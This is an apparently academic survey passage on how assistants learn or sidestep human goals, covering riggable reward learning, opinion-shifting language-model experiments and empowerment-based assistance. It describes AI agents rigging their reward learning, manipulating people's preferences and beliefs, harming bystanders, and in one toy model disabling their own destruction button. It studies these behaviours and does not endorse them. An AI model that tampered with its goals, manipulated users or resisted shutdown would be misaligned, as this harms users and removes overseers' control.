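An agent that is still learning the goal may be able to influence what it learns without changing the person. Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner bought it for cooking or for washing. A switch on the wall determines which goal is correct, and the robot can reach it. Until somebody sets the switch, the robot treats the two goals as equally likely. Doing all the cooking is worth 1 if the goal is cooking, doing all the washing is worth 0.5 if the goal is washing, and each move subtracts 0.05.

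| Plan | Worth if the goal is cooking | Worth if the goal is washing | Worth to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, wash and stop (three moves) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cook, then set the switch to "cooking" (four moves) | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The robot chooses to set the switch, although that plan is worse whether the owner wants cooking or washing. It gains only by making the easier goal the one it is judged on.

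Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that rule this out. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. The robot's switch fails this test. The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the agent is only discovering a fact about the world:

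$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible world. The world determines the right reward function $R$, so the agent's actions can help it learn which world it is in but cannot change $R$.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. We can put the robot in the same position by removing the switch and having it ask one of its two owners, Ana or Ben:

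| What the robot believes | Can it steer the learning? |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben agree, but it doesn't know on what | No, because asking either of them reveals a fact (uninfluenceable) |
| Each is equally likely to say cooking or washing, whatever the other says | Not on average, though the answer may depend on whom it asks (unriggable but influenceable) |
| Ana will say cooking and Ben will say washing | Yes, it asks Ana because cooking is worth more (riggable) |

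The learning rule is the same in all three rows, and only the robot's beliefs differ. A designer therefore can't certify the rule without knowing what the agent will believe when using it.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its own side loses. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this problem disappears, in expectation, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

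An uninfluenceable learning process needs a fact that the agent can't affect. If Ana and Ben disagree, someone has to decide in advance whose answer counts. If a person hasn't yet formed a wish, there may be no fact to learn. Armstrong and colleagues offer a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer still has to choose the counterfactual. One choice is what the person would have wanted if the agent had never been there. Someone planning a kitchen who would never have thought of an island then counts as not wanting one, so the agent has no reason to sketch it. The condition also protects only the learning, so the agent can still change the person. The poet's ambition may be a fact that the agent can't affect, but an agent that serves it will still make him hate poetry.

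### Do assistants and recommenders change people's views?

Experiments have shown that language models can shift people's opinions even when nobody has trained them to. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. Two other groups had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was based on GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones. The researchers had secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good for society and the other's to argue that it is bad.

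The assistant's opinion considerably affected both what people wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. The researchers put other questions between the writing task and the main survey question to make participants less likely to give the answer they thought was wanted. But a survey at the end of the task can't show whether the change lasted.

Jakesch and colleagues designed the test to make influence more likely. In early trials, the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a reminder of its assigned opinion just before each writer's latest sentence. They also chose a topic on which few people have fixed views. The result shows that an assistant with a persistent slant can shift people's views on such a topic, but it does not show that ordinary assistants do.

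In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) used interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions to study how this happens. Reading and judging the assistant's suggestions became a central part of writing and left less room for people's own ideas. The writers didn't notice the assistant's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Bhat also worked on the 2023 experiment, and this study explains its result rather than independently replicating it.

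The best evidence on how long such changes last comes from direct persuasion. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Costello and others found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was talking to. The AI was meant to persuade people in both experiments. The results show how much influence an assistant could have, although Costello's participants moved in the opposite direction from Bob.

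Evidence about recommenders is less direct. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The second experiment measured the effect of the whole platform, including friends' posts and advertising, so we can't attribute its results to the recommender. Neither experiment shows that an algorithm changed what people wanted because doing so increased clicks.

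To show that, researchers would need to separate the changes a recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway. In 2022, Carroll and three co-authors developed a method for estimating such shifts and tested it in simulation. It infers people's hidden preferences from their histories by assuming that they choose Boltzmann-rationally, so its estimates for real people would depend on that assumption. The incentive to change people is well established in theory, and so is the ability of language models to shift opinions, but the link between the two in products people use is still mostly conjecture.

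### Governing how wishes form

Kanwal and Tran argue that since assistants will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, designers should control how this happens. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and lasting values. Their model also keeps the person's beliefs separate from their preferences, and the agent's choices separate from the design of the interface, which people at the company decide. The agent should improve the person's well-being as far as it can within five limits:

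- *Inner coherence*: it must not set the person's layers of preference against each other, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a commitment.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person at the end should not strongly regret the path they took.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences must not move too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: false beliefs that shape the person's preferences must not get worse.
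- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the agent is of what the person wants, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future.

For bounded influence, let $\bar\theta_t^{\pi}$ be the person's expected preferences at time $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ the baseline policy. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\bar\theta_t^{\pi}, \bar\theta_t^{\pi_0}\right) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad d\left(\bar\theta_t^{\pi}, \bar\theta_t^{\pi_0}\right) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}$$

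where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences. $B$ is the total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is the most that any one step may add.

Epistemic integrity is the most useful addition because it distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any. Reflective endorsement, like final reward, doesn't protect Bob, since the conspiracy theorist he becomes has no regrets. But even epistemic integrity can't settle whether someone should grow to love soup or take up poetry, because neither change involves a factual mistake.

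Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for usually recommending inaction, but their own limits avoid the same problem only if someone sets them generously. They leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline. For a teaching assistant, they suggest comparing the student's development with what would happen under a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention would preserve the addiction. They concede that somebody has to judge which changes count as improvements, because the model can't. They haven't tested the framework on people or in simulation.

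This objection also applies to the systems this approach is meant to replace. Designing a recommender to maximise clicks already involves a choice about whose wishes count, but nobody has had to defend it. Writing down a budget and a baseline at least lets people dispute them. It remains unclear who should set them, and a company that earns more from devoted users is a poor candidate.

Letting the person decide which of their wants should count may not settle the matter, because their requests can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Obeying either request overrides the other. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction would avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she no longer cared,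 and she would be truly satisfied. People who disagree about whether it should order the burger can still agree that this is wrong, because Alice didn't ask for false reassurance in either request. It may therefore be easier to agree on limits to how an agent may influence someone than on who that person should become.

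## Can an agent help without inferring the goal at all?

A robot that can't tell whether someone wants tea or soup can still help by moving a chair that blocks the way to both the kettle and the stove. Several groups of researchers have applied this idea by building agents that try to increase how much the person controls what happens next. This avoids the confident mistakes an agent can make when its list of possible goals is wrong.

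### Measuring control in bits

The usual measure of control is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the state they end up in:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

Here $A$ is what the person does from state $s$, and $S'$ is the state they end up in. The entropy $H(S' \mid s)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before seeing the action, and $H(S' \mid A, s)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The maximum is over every way the person could choose their actions, so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they usually do.

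Suppose a person stands in a corridor behind a locked door. Whatever they do, they stay in the corridor. A robot then opens the door, and they can go to the kitchen, the bedroom or the garden, or stay where they are:

| Situation | Uncertainty before seeing the action | Uncertainty after | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Door open | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
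| Door open, but the person's wheelchair goes to one of the three wrong places 30% of the time | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| The robot carries the person to a random place | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Four equally reachable outcomes give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A second door into the same garden would not increase this number, because it leads to no new outcome. In the last row, the person may end up in any of the four places but cannot choose which. The same measure explains why people have more control when an agent responds to teaching. If the robot builds the tall structure whatever they do, they have 0 bits of control over which structure they get.

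### Clearing a path

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference in a small grid world. Heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person trying to reach a goal. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. One version estimated how likely each candidate goal was. Another tried to increase the person's empowerment, which it estimated by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

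Counting end states works in a grid but not where positions vary continuously, so Du and colleagues also tested a faster proxy, the variance of the end states in the simulated futures. This proxy is crude because, in the corridor, it would score being carried to a random place as highly as having the door open. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that it assumes random disturbances are equally strong everywhere.

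Each figure comes from 100 trials, and the average number of steps leaves out the failures:

| Assistant | Success, person in the centre | Steps | Success, person in a corner | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, true goal missing from two candidates | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
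| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Empowerment proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. An empowerment assistant would move the block because it was in the way. With a short, correct list of goals, though, goal inference got the person from the centre of the grid to the goal in about half as many steps. Real people who found a block on their goal would probably complain, but the simulated person could signal only by walking.

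### Sharing the controls

An agent can also do without a list of goals when it and the person steer the same machine. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treated the person's joystick or keyboard input as one more sensor reading. Their agent learns a value $Q$ for each action from its sensors and that input together. It then takes the action closest to the person's, among those that satisfy

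$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \ge (1 - \alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much worse than the best action the person's action can be before the agent overrides it. If the best action is worth 10, the worst is worth 0 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent overrides the person only when their action is worth less than 4. Reddy and colleagues wanted the agent to stay close to the person's input because people steer by watching what their own actions do, and steer worse if the agent keeps ignoring their input.

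The test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags that the agent can't see. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed successfully 15% of the time alone and 29% with help, and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. Twelve people also landed more often and crashed less with the agent's help than alone. With that help, they succeeded more often than the agent did by itself, but also crashed more often.

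In a second task, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The agent had the pad's location but not the identity of the object. With its help, people tended to turn the camera towards the object first and then let the agent fly the drone to the pad.

The method needs no list of goals, but someone has to indicate at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded, so the agent still gets information about the goal through the reward during training. When Reddy and colleagues gave the agent the possible landing sites and an approximately correct model of the pilot, inferring the site worked better than using the raw input.

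Du and colleagues added empowerment to this set-up. Their agent earned a reward for landing in the right place plus a small bonus for keeping the lander controllable, which they measured with the variance proxy. In a study with 20 people, the success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it. Participants also found parts of the task easier with the bonus. They rated their sense of control at 4.7 out of 7 with it and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. The study shows that empowerment can improve an agent that already gets feedback about the goal, but not that it can replace that feedback.

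Two systems from 2022, ASHA and First Contact, applied related ideas to remote control and to interfaces in general. Both account only for the person's influence within a single time step, which is too short for tasks where an early choice matters much later.

### Learning the measure in larger worlds

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made empowerment practical over longer periods. They use *effective empowerment*, which replaces the best the person could do with what the person actually does:

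$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the person's action and $s^+$, a state some random number of steps later. To estimate it, a neural network learns to tell real futures from mismatched ones:

1. It sees recorded moments, each paired with a state that really followed or with one from a different moment.
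2. It learns one score for how well the pair fits given what the person did, and another that ignores the person's action.
3. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action changed the probability of that future, and this becomes the agent's reward:

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

If someone in the corridor is equally likely to go to any of the four places, a step that commits them to the garden raises the probability that they end up there from 1/4 to 1, and the agent receives a reward of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If they are behind a locked door, a step doesn't change the probability of where they end up, so the agent receives no reward. The network doesn't have to simulate the future or list the possible states, so the method can work from images.

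Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and what the person gets. Let $J$ be the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent looks far enough ahead, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $\beta$ is the person's Boltzmann reliability and $e \approx 2.72$. The argument has two steps. Over a long enough period, an action predicts the future only by revealing which goal the person is pursuing. And a Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal their goal only if some actions serve it much better than others, which requires the person to be able to earn a substantial reward.

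High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, but a weak one. Doubling the guaranteed reward takes four times the empowerment. The person's actual reward may already be well above the minimum, in which case more empowerment could lower the actual reward. The guarantee is also an average over goals, so a person with one particular goal has no guaranteed minimum.

That average depends on the strong assumption that every possible reward function is equally likely. In a kitchen, the person would be as likely to want a smashed mug as a full one. Myers and colleagues say the argument can handle other distributions, but the agent then needs a correction that favours the states people want more often. The designer would have to know which states those are.

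In the grid world with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' proxy, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the proxy did worse than moving blocks at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. The scores are average rewards:

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' proxy | Random actions |
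|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment performed best in every kitchen, though no real people took part in the tests. But the reward-inference agent was a weak baseline, because it did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third.

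### A coding assistant that stops at the decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. These assistants often begin well, but then write too much and make a decision that the programmer wanted to make. Ellis and colleagues train the model to write only the predictable part and then stop.

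One method trains a coding assistant on existing programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable each next piece of code is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 40%. The first three have a combined probability of 90%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 36%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the person.

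The link to empowerment is that an action can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability:

$$I(a^H; s^+) \le H(a^H)$$

If the next line is easy to guess, typing it gives the programmer almost no control, so the assistant may as well type it. But some choices that are hard to guess also matter little. For example, a variable's name rarely affects what the program does, yet this assistant would still stop and leave it to the programmer. The method finds choices that the model can't easily predict, which is only a rough guide to the choices that matter.

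In simulations with 554 programming problems, one small model trained this way more than doubled the success rate of a simulated programmer compared with the best alternative. The alternatives included models trained on continuations of fixed or random length, so short suggestions alone don't explain the gain. Eighteen people then tried the assistant alongside an untrained model whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens:

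| | Trained to empower | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less, although they rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. For this study the researchers lowered the threshold to about 6% because people in a pilot preferred it, so the assistant often writes things that are far from certain. The tests also used only short contest problems, where much of the code follows familiar patterns.

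### When more options are not better

Some of the things people want most leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that only maximised their options would get in the way. Du and colleagues saw a small version of this in Lunar Lander. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the agent overrode the pilot and hovered, because a lander can reach more places from mid-air than from the ground.

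Too many options can also make it harder to choose well. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that takes this into account. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate the probability $C_g$ that a person who had that goal would reach it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

$$\log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that a few dependable options count for more than many doubtful ones. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, as before. But suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 2$ chooses from a menu on which one dish is worth 1 to them and the rest are worth 0. With $\zeta = 2$ and no delay:

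| Dishes on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power | Power if they never made mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

The robot would offer about six dishes. For similar reasons, it would sometimes ask for confirmation before taking an action that can't be undone. These results are for toy problems, and Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the measure in experiments. The robot doesn't have to guess an individual's goal, but it still needs a model of how a person with each goal would behave, and that model could be wrong.

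Counting all goals equally doesn't make the agent neutral between them, because the count depends on how the designer divides up the world. Suppose a robot is helping a person in a corridor and can open only one of two doors. The first leads to the kitchen and the bedroom, and the second to the garden. If the designer's map treats the garden as one place, the first door gives the person three possible outcomes, including staying put, and the second gives two, so the robot opens the first. If the map lists 20 separate spots in the garden, the second door gives 21 outcomes and the robot opens that one instead, although nothing about the person has changed.

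### Bystanders

Empowering one person can take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to the grid world with movable boxes. They trained assistants to help only the user, then checked whether the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each kind of assistant:

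| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses control: user's empowerment as objective | Bystander loses control: user's inferred goal as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise.

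So the problem isn't unique to empowerment, and the alternative did worse when the assistant was powerful. The percentages count how often the bystander lost any control at all, compared with having a random assistant rather than no assistant. Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the bystander had lost control, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less.

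Adding up people's power also allows the agent to take everything from one person if others gain enough. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power limits this with a fairness setting, which someone still has to choose. For example, if four people start with one bit of power each and the setting is 2, nothing that three of them gain can make up for the fourth losing their bit.

### Does this remove the incentive to influence people?

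An agent that maximises a person's control is not rewarded for high ratings, so it gains nothing by hiding a burnt pan or by making someone prefer soup, which is easier to make. With this objective, the recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would have no incentive to do so.

Effective empowerment can replace these incentives with others, because it depends on what people actually do. If someone makes tea every evening, that choice carries 0 bits, even if they could easily have made soup. If they chose at random between tea and soup, it would carry 1 bit. An agent could therefore raise its score by disrupting a habit the person is happy with. The cooking tests could not have shown this problem, because the simulated cook's habits were fixed. Ellis and colleagues' method avoids it during training, since the assistant learns from existing programs and has nobody to influence.

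Heitzig and Potham also note that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to cooperate, for instance by persuading two neighbours that each can trust the other. In their toy model, the robot usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help for good. They aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases their measure of people's power. That reason is weak if the measure is wrong, and they warn that it almost certainly misses some aspects of power.

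Klyubin's measure of empowerment does not capture the harm of false beliefs about the world. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that the neighbours are spying can still walk to the kitchen, the bedroom or the garden, so by this measure they have lost no empowerment. Sharma and colleagues also call for assistants that support people's long-term empowerment, but they mean that people should be able to judge and act for themselves.

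Du and colleagues, and Heitzig and Potham, suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. The agent could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, so that a smashed mug would no longer count as much as a cup of tea. But such an agent would score higher whenever the person's likely goals were easy to reach, so it would again have a reason to change what the person wants.
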